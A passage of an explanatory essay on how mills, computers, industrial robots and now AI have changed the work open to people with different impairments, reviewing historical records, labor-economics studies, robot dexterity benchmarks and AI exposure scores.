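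The mills had caused many of these impairments. Joseph Habergam started work in a Yorkshire mill at seven. Within six months his knees and ankles were giving way, and his brother and sister had to drag him to the mill. History Workshop's *unwritten histories of disabled workers* quotes his testimony to a parliamentary committee in 1832, when he was 17, that he had to work as often as he could because the mill would not pay him otherwise. By then he could do no work at all, according to Richard Oastler, who was campaigning for shorter factory hours and had reason to choose the worst cases. Still, the example shows why the presence of many impaired workers in a mill is not evidence that the mill suited them. The work had injured some of them, and they could not afford to leave.

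Deaf people fitted into the textile mills unusually well. Power looms were so loud that hearing weavers talked by lip-reading and hand signs, and many lost their hearing. From 1844 the Yorkshire Institution for the Deaf and Dumb surveyed its former pupils and found them working as power-loom weavers, woolcombers and pattern designers. One of them, James Scott, packed worsted yarn for a mill owner who praised him warmly but had not raised his wage of twelve shillings a week since 1852. The school had an interest in collecting good references, so its survey may give too cheerful a picture.

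In the United States, deaf people found a similar niche in printing. Such niches give people with one impairment a way into work, but they also mean that a single new machine can put a large part of the group at risk at once.

None of this shows whether impaired people did better or worse than before the factories. Records from East Flanders allow a rough comparison for deaf people, because conscription lists, censuses and a school register identify individuals born as early as 1748. The comparison includes 273 people who were deaf from birth or early childhood and 275 hearing siblings. Some were born before 1810. The rest were born between 1830 and 1860 and grew up as mills were replacing home spinning and weaving.

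In the earlier group, deaf people were already more likely than their siblings to have no occupation, and the gap then widened. In towns, unemployment rose by 17% among deaf people and 6% among their siblings. In the countryside, it rose by 13% and 10%, respectively. But deaf people who had work became less likely to be casual day laborers, while their siblings became more likely to be. More of them were tailors, shoemakers and seamstresses, trades that the province's new deaf schools taught. Officials often failed to record the work of women and of people living with relatives, so some of those listed without an occupation were probably working.

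In East Flanders, industrialization made it harder for deaf people to find work, as Finkelstein's theory predicts, but they had not been on equal terms before it. The schools may have reduced the harm, though American evidence suggests otherwise. *Now published* (2025), from Economist Writing Every Day, describes a study of deaf Americans between 1850 and 1910, which found that access to a state school for the deaf led to worse economic outcomes in adulthood. The study's speculative explanation is that children attended for the company of other deaf people. The Flemish records show that the trades taught in the schools grew, but not how the same pupils would have fared without the schools.

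### How schools made mild intellectual disability visible

A child who learned slowly did not stand out in a village where few people read. Compulsory schooling put children of the same age in one room and gave them the same lessons, so teachers could see who fell behind. Bakker's *Professional competence and the classification and selection of pupils* (2020) examines the day schools for "feebleminded" children that opened in the Netherlands from 1900. These schools were meant to make mass schooling more efficient, presumably by letting ordinary classes move faster.

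Educators' categories show how closely they tied the diagnosis to schoolwork. *Mentally Defective Children in The Public Schools*, a 1908 article, described "dull" children, about 10% of younger pupils, who did badly in class but seemed intelligent in ordinary conversation. The suggested causes included poor food, a poor home and foreign birth, so many of these children may have had no lasting impairment. Below them came the "backward" and then the "feeble-minded", with no sharp line between the two.

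*The Present Status of The Subnormal Class* (1919) favored a different course of study for "manual minded" children, who could not learn to read. Farms and building sites had always employed such people without needing to label them. *Not Simply Bad and Incorrigible* (Gelb, 1989) observed that the vast majority of Americans labeled as retarded were in the mildest category and had no sign of brain disease. Almost all came from poor families, often from minorities.

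Being labeled at school did not necessarily put someone at a disadvantage at work. A boy who failed at school could leave at fourteen and do well as a laborer. But difficulty with reading became a greater disadvantage as jobs came to involve written orders, forms and diplomas, and it ruled out office work. The evidence for this later effect on employment is weaker than the evidence about classification in schools, which kept records of it.

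Severe intellectual disabilities were obvious even in people who had never been to school, and many people who had them spent their lives in institutions. Even in their case, inability to work does not fully explain why they had no paid jobs. Rose describes inmates of asylums and "idiot schools" who cleaned, farmed, cooked, sewed and looked after one another without pay. The institutions called this training for life outside, but it rarely led to release.

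A man like the warehouse worker might have farmed with his brothers in 1800 without anyone diagnosing him. He would probably also have been poor and dependent on them.

### Skill-biased change and routine tasks

Economists first explained the effect of computers on pay by skill-biased technological change, which raises the demand for some skills relative to others. In the United States during the 1980s, the number of college graduates grew, and so did their pay compared with everyone else's. A larger supply should have lowered their relative pay, so demand for them must have grown faster still. In the standard model, the pay gap grows each year by roughly

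(growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) ÷ σ,

where σ measures how easily firms can substitute one group of workers for the other. If demand for graduates grows 4.5% faster than demand for other workers, their numbers grow 3% faster, and σ is 1.5, the gap widens by about 1% a year.

Technology does not always favor the educated. Flemish mills replaced home producers, who often had a craft, with cheap unskilled labor. But if computers favored graduates, they should have increased the disadvantage of disabled people on average, because disabled people are less likely to have degrees. The theory that computers favored graduates doesn't predict how the effects would differ between impairments, because it treats skill as a single scale.

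In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed a more precise account based on tasks instead of people. They call a task routine if someone can write down every step in advance, which lets a programmer turn the steps into code. Adding up a payroll is routine, but arguing a legal case isn't, and neither is cleaning a hotel room, where the mess is different every time.

| Kind of task | Examples | Main effect of computers |
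|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Replaced workers |
| Routine manual | Repetitive sorting and assembly | Replaced workers |
| Abstract | Diagnosis, legal writing, management | Made workers more productive and raised demand for them |
| Nonroutine manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little direct effect |

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) used American data from 1960 to 1998 and found that the industries that computerized fastest also moved furthest from routine tasks toward abstract ones. It estimated that these shifts explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

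The task account implies different effects for different impairments. Computers should have increased demand for people like the programmer, provided they had the education, because abstract work needs little strength or mobility. Computers also gave people who could not hold a pen or lift a file another way to do the work. Autor, Levy and Murnane measured routine manual work by how much finger dexterity a job required, so computers replaced some work that a person with paralyzed hands could never have done.

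The implication is worse for people with intellectual disabilities. Job coaches often teach a task by breaking it into fixed steps, and computers can take over tasks that break down this way. Simple filing, counting and sorting were therefore at risk, although they were among the easiest office jobs for this group to learn. Cleaning and similar manual work survived, and many people with intellectual disabilities do it well, but it requires more judgment about what to do next.

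### Spinal cord injury and computer use

Economists have an unusual chance to test what computers did for people with a physical impairment when a sudden injury causes paralysis, because they can compare the same person's work before and after. *Labor Market Effects of Spinal Cord Injuries* (Krueger and Kruse, 1995) examines whether computers reduced the economic damage from these injuries. Kruse, Krueger and Drastal (1997) later published a summary with more of the figures.

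In 1994 the researchers surveyed 391 New Jersey adults who had injured their spinal cords within the previous ten years, and 71 of their former co-workers. They also obtained earnings records from 1985 to 1994 for 463 people with such injuries and 5,073 other state residents. About half the survey sample had quadriplegia, and the rest had paraplegia, which leaves the arms working.

Of the injured people, 81% had jobs at the time of the injury, but only 30% did when interviewed, compared with the 76% expected for uninjured people with similar characteristics. Those who went back to work earned only 4.9% less per hour than before, but their average week fell from 42.4 hours to 35.8. Their weekly pay fell by a quarter, while their former co-workers' pay rose by 16%.

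The share of workers in white-collar jobs rose from 49% before injury to 83% after it, partly because white-collar workers were more likely to return to work and partly because many blue-collar workers switched. Almost two-thirds of those with jobs after injury used a computer at work, compared with fewer than a third of the sample before injury. Those who used a computer earned far more than those who did not, even after the researchers adjusted for education, age and other characteristics.

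| Adjusted average weekly pay | Used a computer at work | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with a spinal cord injury | $873 | $376 |
| Workers without one | $859 | $584 |

The table does not prove that a computer made up for the whole loss of pay among those who worked, because the people who had computer jobs were not a random selection of injured people. Those who found work after their injury had earned an average of $17.82 an hour before it, compared with $13.09 for those who did not. Among college graduates, 61% had a job, compared with 15% of high school graduates, and the college graduates were also far more likely to use a computer. The researchers could adjust for whether someone had a degree, but not for drive, family support or an employer's willingness to help.

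Most of the difference in weekly pay also came from hours. Injured computer users earned about 36% more per hour than injured non-users, but 133% more per week. Computers may have let people work longer by sparing them physical effort, or people with more stamina may have been the ones who could take full-time jobs, which were more likely to involve a computer. The sample is also small, since only about 117 people in the survey had jobs.

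Research on other workers gives more reason for caution. Krueger had earlier estimated that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15% more than similar people who did not. *Computers and the Wage Structure* objects that his estimates are more than twice the return to a year of schooling, which is a lot for a skill that many people pick up on the job. The economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found that German workers who used pencils, or who sat down to work, also earned considerably more than others. Pencil users earned more because people in better-paid jobs tend to use pencils, not because pencils raised their pay. When researchers gave free computers to randomly chosen college students and followed them for seven years, they found no effect on earnings, although the estimates were imprecise.

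In the New Jersey survey, people who had used a computer at work before their injury took about 40% less time to find a new job, and their earnings recovered better. They were not significantly more likely to ever return to work. This is the survey's most convincing comparison because the injury cannot have influenced earlier computer use, though it is still imperfect, since people who used computers at work in the 1980s tended to have better jobs already.

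The study's more reliable findings are that people with severe physical impairments who found work mostly got desk jobs, and that education strongly affected who got them. It does not show that giving an injured laborer a computer would have raised his pay by $500 a week. Age also affects who can move to desk work. In Denmark, about half of workers injured on the job between the ages of 20 and 25 go on to higher education, typically to qualify for less physical work, but workers over 50 do not.

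### What is different about AI

When mills and computers eliminated some kinds of work, some impaired people took up other kinds. Deaf Flemings learned tailoring, and paralyzed workers in New Jersey moved into offices. AI may now close off office work. People kept doing abstract work after computers arrived because nobody could write down its steps for a program to follow. Current AI systems learn from examples instead, so they can do much of that work.

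People with intellectual disabilities are better placed to do the dexterous work that remains, but the history suggests they may not be hired for it. Ford's factories had jobs for blind men, and other car factories that hired no blind men presumably had such jobs too. Displaced office workers would also give employers more applicants to choose from.

AI may also help people who did not use earlier computers. In the New Jersey survey, 85% of injured college graduates used a computer, but only 7% of injured people who had not finished high school did. Using a computer in 1994 generally required reading and typing, but people can now use software that listens and talks without doing either.

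## What industrial robots did to people with different impairments

*Automation and Disability* (Vu and Yin, 2026) compares how industrial robots in the United States affected people with different impairments. The New Jersey survey did not allow this comparison because it covered only people with spinal cord injuries. The paper estimates that robots reduced employment most among people who have trouble seeing or hearing and had no clear effect on people with cognitive limitations. Parts of this ranking are statistically weak, and the study has no data on the jobs that people with each limitation held before the robots arrived.

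Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble and move materials without an operator. Carmakers and their suppliers accounted for 81% of new American installations between 2004 and 2016, according to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026).

### How the study isolates the effect of robots

Vu and Yin used data from the census and the American Community Survey, which do not record whether a person lost a job to a robot. They therefore compared places, using the design of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). That design divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, each a group of counties that forms one local labor market. For each zone, Vu and Yin calculated how much the employment rate changed in 1990–2000, 2000–2010 and 2010–2019, separately for people with and without disabilities.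 Then they checked whether employment rates fell more, or rose less, where exposure to robots rose more.

Nobody counts robots by commuting zone either, so exposure is an estimate based on each zone's mix of industries:

exposure = sum over industries of s × [(R₁ − R₀) ÷ L − g × (R₀ ÷ L)]

Here, s is the industry's share of the zone's jobs in 1990. R₀ and R₁ are the numbers of robots the industry used nationally at the start and end of the period, L is its national workforce in 1990, in thousands, and g is the growth of its output. The first term in the brackets is the number of robots the industry added per thousand workers. The second term subtracts the robots it would have added simply by growing.

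Suppose the car industry started with 20 robots per thousand workers, added 62 more and increased its output by 10%. The bracket comes to 62 − 2 = 60, where 2 is 10% of the original 20. A zone with a tenth of its jobs in car making would get 6 robots per thousand workers from that industry, and a zone with no car factories would get none. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it applies national shifts to local shares of jobs.

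Comparing exposure with employment directly could make robots look harmless, because carmakers may buy robots and hire workers at the same time when sales are booming. Vu and Yin therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts robot adoption but should not affect local employment in any other way. They recalculated exposure using robot adoption in the same industries in seven European countries and each zone's industry shares from 1970, before industrial robots were common. French and Swedish carmakers presumably bought robots because the machines had become better or cheaper, not because of conditions in Ohio. Vu and Yin then related employment only to the part of American exposure that the European figures predict.

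The instrument would be invalid if European robots hurt American workers in another way, for instance by helping European factories take customers from American ones. Controlling for imports from those countries barely changed the results.

### The effect on disabled people as a whole

An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of how much zones typically differ, lowered the employment rate of disabled people by 1.05 percentage points. One standard deviation was 0.49 robots per thousand workers, and the average zone gained 1.58 robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014. The implied effect over those years is

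−1.05 ÷ 0.49 × 1.58 ≈ −3.4 percentage points.

The same calculation gives −3.7 points for people without disabilities, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

These effects are surprisingly large. They imply that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate of non-disabled people by about 2.4 points, six times the 0.39 points that Acemoglu and Restrepo found for the whole population between 1990 and 2007. Vu and Yin follow the version of the design in Lerch's *From Blue to Steel-Collar Jobs* (2021), which also produced larger estimates than Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Lerch attributes this to comparing zones within the same state instead of across a wider region.

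For later years, economists disagree even about the direction of the effect. Altindag and colleagues used a similar instrument and found that between 2004 and 2016, employment did not fall in zones that gained more robots, and applications for disability insurance declined there. They found that employment rose among people aged 55 to 64, but Vu and Yin found losses in that age group among both disabled and non-disabled people.

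Vu and Yin's estimate that robots displaced about 213,000 disabled workers also uses the wrong population. They multiply 3.39 percentage points by the 6.3 million disabled people who work, but the 3.39 points are a share of all disabled people of working age. At the 37% employment rate in their data, 6.3 million workers imply about 17 million disabled people of working age, which would raise the estimate to about 570,000. Both estimates also assume that local job losses add up to a national loss, although cheaper goods from automated factories may create jobs elsewhere.

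The study also divides people by education. Among people without disabilities, robots lowered employment by 4.7 points for those without a college degree and by 1.6 points for those with one. Among disabled people, the losses were 3.7 and 2.9 points. Vu and Yin conclude that a degree protects disabled workers less than it protects other workers. The 0.8-point gap between disabled people with and without degrees is smaller than its margin of error, so a degree may not have protected them at all. But that gap also doesn't differ significantly from the 3.1-point gap among people without disabilities, so a degree may have protected both groups equally.

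A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure lowered average wages by about 0.13% for disabled workers without a degree, compared with 1% for similar workers without disabilities. Vu and Yin infer that disabled workers mainly lost jobs rather than pay. But average wages cover only people who still have jobs, so if employers laid off their lowest-paid workers first, the average could stay level even if the remaining workers took pay cuts.

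### Estimates by type of limitation

The estimates by type of limitation group seeing and hearing together. The table scales them all to 1.58 robots per thousand workers, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Limitation | Period | Change in employment rate, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing or hearing | 2000–2019 | −5.5 | −9.0 to −1.9 |
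| Walking or climbing stairs | 2000–2019 | −2.3 | −4.6 to 0.0 |
| Concentrating, remembering or deciding | 2000–2019 | −0.9 | −2.9 to +1.1 |
| Doing errands alone | 1990–2019 | −1.8 | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| Dressing or bathing | 1990–2019 | +0.6 | −0.6 to +1.7 |
| Any of these | 2000–2019 | −3.0 | −4.8 to −1.2 |
| None | 2000–2019 | −3.9 | −4.9 to −3.0 |

A significant loss in one group and a nonsignificant loss in another do not show that the groups differ. People with cognitive limitations could have lost almost three points, and people with sensory limitations only two. The proper test divides the difference between two estimates by the standard error of that difference, and by convention a ratio above about 2 is significant. Vu and Yin report no such tests between limitations. If the estimates are independent, the ratios are:

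| Larger loss, compared with smaller loss | Difference, percentage points | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing or hearing, compared with cognitive | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Seeing or hearing, compared with walking | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Walking, compared with cognitive | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Seeing or hearing, compared with no limitation | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| No limitation, compared with cognitive | 3.0 | 2.7 |

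The estimates are probably not independent, because they come from the same places and some people have several limitations. If a local boom or slump moves every group's employment in the same direction, the true ratios are higher. But the ratio for people with sensory limitations and people with none cannot exceed 1.2, however closely the two estimates are correlated. Vu and Yin call that difference significant in their introduction, but their figures do not support this. The ratio for people with cognitive limitations and people with none is at least about 2, so that difference is better supported.

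The difference between sensory and cognitive limitations passes the test with a ratio of 2.2, but that is not strong evidence because it is one of ten possible comparisons among five limitations. The clearest difference, with a ratio of 3.2, is between people with sensory limitations and people who have difficulty dressing or bathing, though those estimates cover different periods.

Measuring losses in percentage points also makes groups with higher employment rates look more vulnerable. Non-disabled people lost 3.9 points from an employment rate of about 72%, or roughly one job in 18. If robots had eliminated the same fraction of jobs in every group, at 2023 employment rates people with sensory limitations would have lost about 3 points, people with cognitive limitations 2.2 and people who have trouble walking 1.7. These losses, and the equivalent loss for people who have difficulty with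 errands, all fall within the ranges in the first table. Only people who have difficulty dressing or bathing seem to have lost a smaller fraction. The results are therefore consistent with robots eliminating a similar share of jobs in most groups.

### How much depends on the car industry

The standard errors may be too small. The formula covers 19 industries, but the car industry accounts for 96% of the weight in Vu and Yin's main estimate. Altindag and colleagues calculate that their similar instrument contains the equivalent of about two independent industry changes, and warn that the usual standard errors can then be misleading.

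The study in effect compares car-making areas with the rest of the country, so anything else that happened to those areas could look like an effect of robots. For example, General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009. Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main sample in 2007 to avoid the recession that began that year, but the estimates for sensory, cognitive and walking limitations cover 2000 to 2019. When Vu and Yin left out the car industry, the estimated loss for disabled people shrank but did not disappear.

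### Changes in who counted as disabled

The estimates for limitations in seeing, hearing, walking or concentrating start in 2000 because the 1990 census did not ask about them as later surveys did. Vu and Yin scaled these per-robot estimates by the growth in robots between 1993 and 2014, so the figure of −5.5 points is an extrapolation to a different period rather than an observed loss.

The Census Bureau rewrote its disability questions in 2008, though Vu and Yin treat the questions from 2000 onward as consistent. Brault (2009), in *Review of Changes to the Measurement of Disability*, warned against comparing answers from before and after the change. The old question about physical limitations mentioned reaching, lifting and carrying as well as walking and climbing stairs. The new one covers only walking and climbing stairs, so a man with a damaged shoulder could count as having a physical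 limitation in 2000 but not in 2010. The old question about mental limitations mentioned learning, which the new one leaves out.

The study's method accounts for a change in wording that had the same effect throughout a region, but not for one that had a larger effect in factory towns, where damaged shoulders may be more common.

Robots may also have changed who reports a limitation, which could affect the results because the surveys do not follow the same people over time. If a laid-off welder starts describing his bad knees as a serious difficulty, he joins the disabled group without a job and lowers its employment rate, even though nobody already in the group has lost a job. Earlier research cited by Altindag and colleagues found that robots can also prevent injuries. Some people who would otherwise have had mild impairments and kept their jobs would then never join the group, which would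 also lower its employment rate.

### Why people with sensory limitations might have lost more

Vu and Yin suggest that people with sensory impairments had trouble adapting when factories reorganized, or that communication barriers kept them from retraining or moving into service jobs. They also say that these workers were concentrated in the kinds of factory work that robots took over. The first two explanations are about finding work after a layoff, and the third is about who gets laid off. Vu and Yin don't test any of them. In their appendix model, people with sensory impairments are likely to lose the most, but only under the assumption that almost none of the jobs created by automation suit them.

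Lerch found that robots reduced employment more among men than among women, and more among racial and ethnic minorities than among white people. He then sorted occupations by the physical and mental work they involve and showed that men and minority workers held more of the blue-collar jobs. Researchers could test for differences between impairments by doing the same analysis for each limitation, preferably separating blind people from deaf people, whose jobs may have little in common.

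Factory work may also have caused some of the hearing loss, as power looms did among weavers. If so, many people with hearing difficulty would be factory workers, and robots would harm many people in the group even if deafness made it no harder to keep a job or find a new one.

### From robots to AI

Vu and Yin argue that a technology's effect on disabled workers depends on how their limitations fit the tasks it takes over and the tasks it leaves. This plausibly applies to AI too, but the ranking of impairments probably won't carry over, because robots replaced manual tasks. The programmer with quadriplegia belongs to the group that has difficulty dressing or bathing. Robots had no measurable effect on this group, probably because few people in it could do factory work, but AI can do much of her work. The warehouse worker's group also lost little, but his job may still be at risk from robots.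 They can move materials, and during the years of the study most of them were in car factories.

A group can also lose jobs that no machine has taken over. In Lerch's estimates, minority workers' larger job losses came mainly from local service businesses rather than factories. Laid-off factory workers have less to spend, which reduces demand for local services. Lerch suspects that discrimination affected who lost the service jobs. If AI lowered office workers' incomes, a cleaner or kitchen worker with an intellectual disability could lose his job in the same way, even if AI could do none of his work.

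Economists will find it hard to repeat this design for AI. Robots spread mainly through one industry, which let researchers compare car-making towns with other towns. AI is spreading through office work in almost every industry, so comparing occupations is more promising. To do that, researchers need to know which occupations people with each impairment work in, and the published American tables do not show this.

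## How automating cognitive tasks changes the jobs a person can do

Industrial robots took over work that factories could arrange around the machine, with parts arriving in the same place every time. AI is taking over reading, writing and decision-making. The jobs left for a disabled person depend on whether manual work stays harder to automate than cognitive work, and for how long.

### Why hands are hard to automate

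In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to people even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

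Part of the paradox is out of date. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Running is a very old skill, so age alone can't explain why some tasks are still hard for robots. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) compares the sprint with doing laundry. A running track is predictable, and its finish line doesn't move. A shirt may be inside out, with a sleeve caught under a towel, and it changes shape as soon as the robot lifts a corner. A person feels the cloth slip and adjusts her grip without thinking. No robot can yet reliably do the whole chore, from carrying the basket to ironing.

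One obstacle to building capable robotic hands is a shortage of training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had been recording how people move their fingers. The usual way to collect this data was to have an operator steer a robot hand remotely. According to Pei's *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), this is slow with 20 joints, and the operator can't feel how hard the hand is pressing. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) also predicts that the pace of progress will depend partly on the supply of good training data.

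Companies have started collecting that data directly from human hands. One has reportedly sent sensor gloves costing about $200 each to more than 2,000 people. In another project that Pei describes, a robot's average task completion rose from 30% to 71% as its makers increased the first-person training video from 1,000 hours to 20,000. If results like these continue, the shortage will be temporary. But a physical skill does not transfer between robots as easily as software does between computers, because a hand with different joints or sensors has to move differently to do the same task.

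Hardware is another obstacle, though a shrinking one. A well-known research robot hand costs more than $100,000, while a newer one with 22 independently driven joints sells for about $6,500. Durability is less certain. Pei calculates that a hand rated for 300,000 grasps would reach that number in 30 to 38 days if it made 8,000 to 10,000 a day, though this estimate isn't based on observed failures. *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes a magazine's verdict that robot hands built to human proportions end up fragile, expensive or both, and for now suit only research and demonstrations.

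### What robot hands could do in late 2026

The most informative recent test, *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), trained AI systems on human demonstrations and then gave them 50 simulated tasks for robot hands, such as setting two knobs or placing a lid. Human operators, who used gloves to control the simulated hands, completed every task. The best system trained on all the tasks succeeded in 29.1% of its attempts, even though it had about three times as long as most of the operators had needed. The failures therefore came from the software's control of the hands, not from the hands themselves.

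Many systems reached the right object and then made a mistake. Some accidentally pressed a button while closing their grip, or failed to hold two things in place at once. They almost never managed to use tools or fit parts together precisely. *DexSuite* (2026), another set of tests, also found that precise tool use and handling several objects in sequence remained difficult. GPT-6, a general-purpose OpenAI model not trained on the HandsOn tasks, succeeded at them 5.2% of the time, and 1.9% of the time on 16 further tasks that combined skills in new ways.

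Pei judges that commercial use of robots with dexterous hands is well established in grasping and sorting, less so in assembly and tool use, and barely present in homes, laboratories, medicine or any work with soft and fragile objects. Restaurants typically want a robot to succeed more than 95% of the time before they commit to it. One two-handed system for assembling food reached 75% after 26 hours of training. Most customers are still running trials, and Pei found no peer-reviewed study of whether such robots pay for themselves.

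Jobs that require dexterity are therefore not equally safe from automation. Warehouse workers lift and sort boxes, which is close to what robots do best. According to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, Amazon has more than a million robots in its facilities, though most have limited autonomy. Robots will take longer to do the work of hotel cleaners and care aides, who handle cloth, clutter and people.

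### How long the difference may last

Robot makers and their suppliers give the shortest forecasts. The head of Neura Robotics predicts that machines will take over every physical task within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. In January 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed that humanoid robots would match human ability that year. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, contrasts his claim with researchers' findings that robots usually fail at anything outside their training. The HandsOn results from October also fall far short of human ability.

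People who build or study robots without making such promises mostly expect a longer wait:

- Of 3,000 people at a robotics debate, 80% said that robots would not replace human workers soon, according to Nautilus' *Are humanoid robots the end of human work*.
- Of 61 specialists at the software company SoftServe, 85% expected robots to need at least five to ten years to become an ordinary part of daily life, as the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя* reported in October 2026.
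- GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of expected scientific advances, puts major breakthroughs in robot hardware about 15 years away.
- In a survey covered by Robotics and Automation News (2025), 53.7% of respondents thought that robots able to adjust to new tasks without constant human control were achievable within five years.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because a robot could learn to adapt years before it became cheap and reliable enough to replace a cleaner. Researchers disagree about whether present methods will ever produce such a robot. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argues that they won't produce human dexterity on any useful timescale (Edwards, 2025, *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is ‘pure fantasy’*). But a model from the startup Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load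 a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had trained it to do.

Robots seem likely to take over most manual work in five to fifteen years, and sorting and moving goods sooner. In that time, the programmer with quadriplegia could lose much of her career. But a 20-year-old who takes a cleaning job today would still have decades left to work when robots became able to do that job.

### Signs of lost office work

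Some evidence suggests that AI is already eliminating cognitive jobs, but it is not conclusive. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US estimated in a November 2026 report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) adds that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

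The report names AI only as a possible cause. The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that office employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on that assumption, but it starts only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do far less office work than it can now. Higher interest rates and pandemic over-hiring could explain at least the early losses.

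Call centers are a more direct test, because chatbots can plainly answer routine questions. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. But the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in contact centers and related services in 2025, according to an industry association figure cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). Some of the jobs that rich countries lost may have moved rather than disappeared.

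*Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*, a June 2026 New York Times article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, found little firm evidence that AI had hurt the overall labor market. Many economists it describes worry less about programmers than about bookkeepers, payroll clerks and customer service representatives. This concern is relevant to disabled office workers, who are more likely than other office workers to be clerks.

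The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US also found that the missing jobs resulted from reduced hiring, not layoffs. If so, office workers who already have jobs may notice little, while people looking for their first desk job may find none. Most disabled people of working age have no job, so a count of layoffs would miss much of the effect on them.

### How exposure scores are built

Job losses are hard to trace to AI, so many researchers estimate which occupations AI could affect. Most start from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates the abilities they require. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. A task scores 1 if the model could save that much time alone,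 ½ if it would need additional software, and 0 if it couldn't even with that software.

An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, which Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, weight by working time:

exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × task score)

A hypothetical payroll clerk spends 45% of her time on tasks that AI alone could speed up, 35% on tasks that AI could speed up only with software that doesn't exist yet, and 20% on tasks it couldn't help with. If the tasks that need new software count half, her occupation's exposure score is 0.45 + 0.35 × ½ = 0.625. The score would be 0.45 if those tasks didn't count and 0.80 if they counted in full.

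Giving a score of ½ to tasks that need additional software is a convention, and it greatly affects the estimates. Using the 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues count 36.2 million American workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The number falls to 5.5 million if these tasks score 0 and rises to 74.1 million if they score 1. In their own index, the share of workers above 0.5 ranges from 23% to 53%, depending on what background information the rating models receive and whether the researchers adjust the scores to match actual use of AI.

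Exposure scores for individual occupations can also change substantially. The score for paralegals rises from 0.53 in the 2023 scores to 0.86 in one version of the newer index, while the score for pediatricians falls from 0.48 to 0.05. The ranking of occupations is more stable than their scores, and better-paid workers are more exposed in every version. Average exposure is between 0.09 and 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth of workers and between 0.42 and 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth.

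Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, warn against treating the scores as forecasts. When other researchers applied the 2023 rules with three newer AI models as raters, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix cognitive and physical tasks. These mixed occupations matter especially to disabled workers, because a person with either a cognitive or a physical limit may be unable to do them.

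Nor does a high score mean that a job will disappear, since AI can help a worker without replacing her.

### A scale from programming to lifting

The exposure scores largely reflect a general difference between cognitive and manual jobs, which has nothing to do with AI as such. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) applied principal component analysis to 232 O*NET ratings of each occupation's skills, abilities and conditions. This method finds the weighted combination of ratings that varies most across occupations. Reading, writing, programming and computer use count toward one end of the resulting scale, while manual dexterity, strength, limb coordination and repairing things count toward the other.

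The researchers built this scale without using AI scores, yet it ranks occupations much as a combined measure of AI exposure does, with a correlation of 0.87. The two measures are not fully independent, because both draw on O*NET, but their similarity supports treating AI as a technology that mainly affects the cognitive side of work. The exposure measure is less closely related to actual use. Its correlation with the share of workers in an occupation who report using AI is only 0.28. The researchers also estimate that disabled workers' employment rose in more exposed occupations after 2022, but they don't attribute this to AI.

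The less exposed jobs are also less pleasant, so a person who gains access to them doesn't necessarily get a good job. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compared 754 occupations and found that those with lower exposure had more hazards, more dirt and more repetitive or closely controlled work. Much of the association disappeared after adjusting for physical demands, training and pay, so it mostly reflects the same contrast between desk and manual work.

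The scale explains only a third of the variation among occupations, and a single scale can't describe jobs that need both kinds of ability or neither. An electrician has to read wiring diagrams and work with her hands, while a lobby attendant may need to do little of either. Both jobs could fall near the middle of the scale, yet a person with a physical or cognitive impairment might well be able to do the attendant's job but not the electrician's, so exposure scores alone can't show who gains and who loses.

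### Jobs within reach

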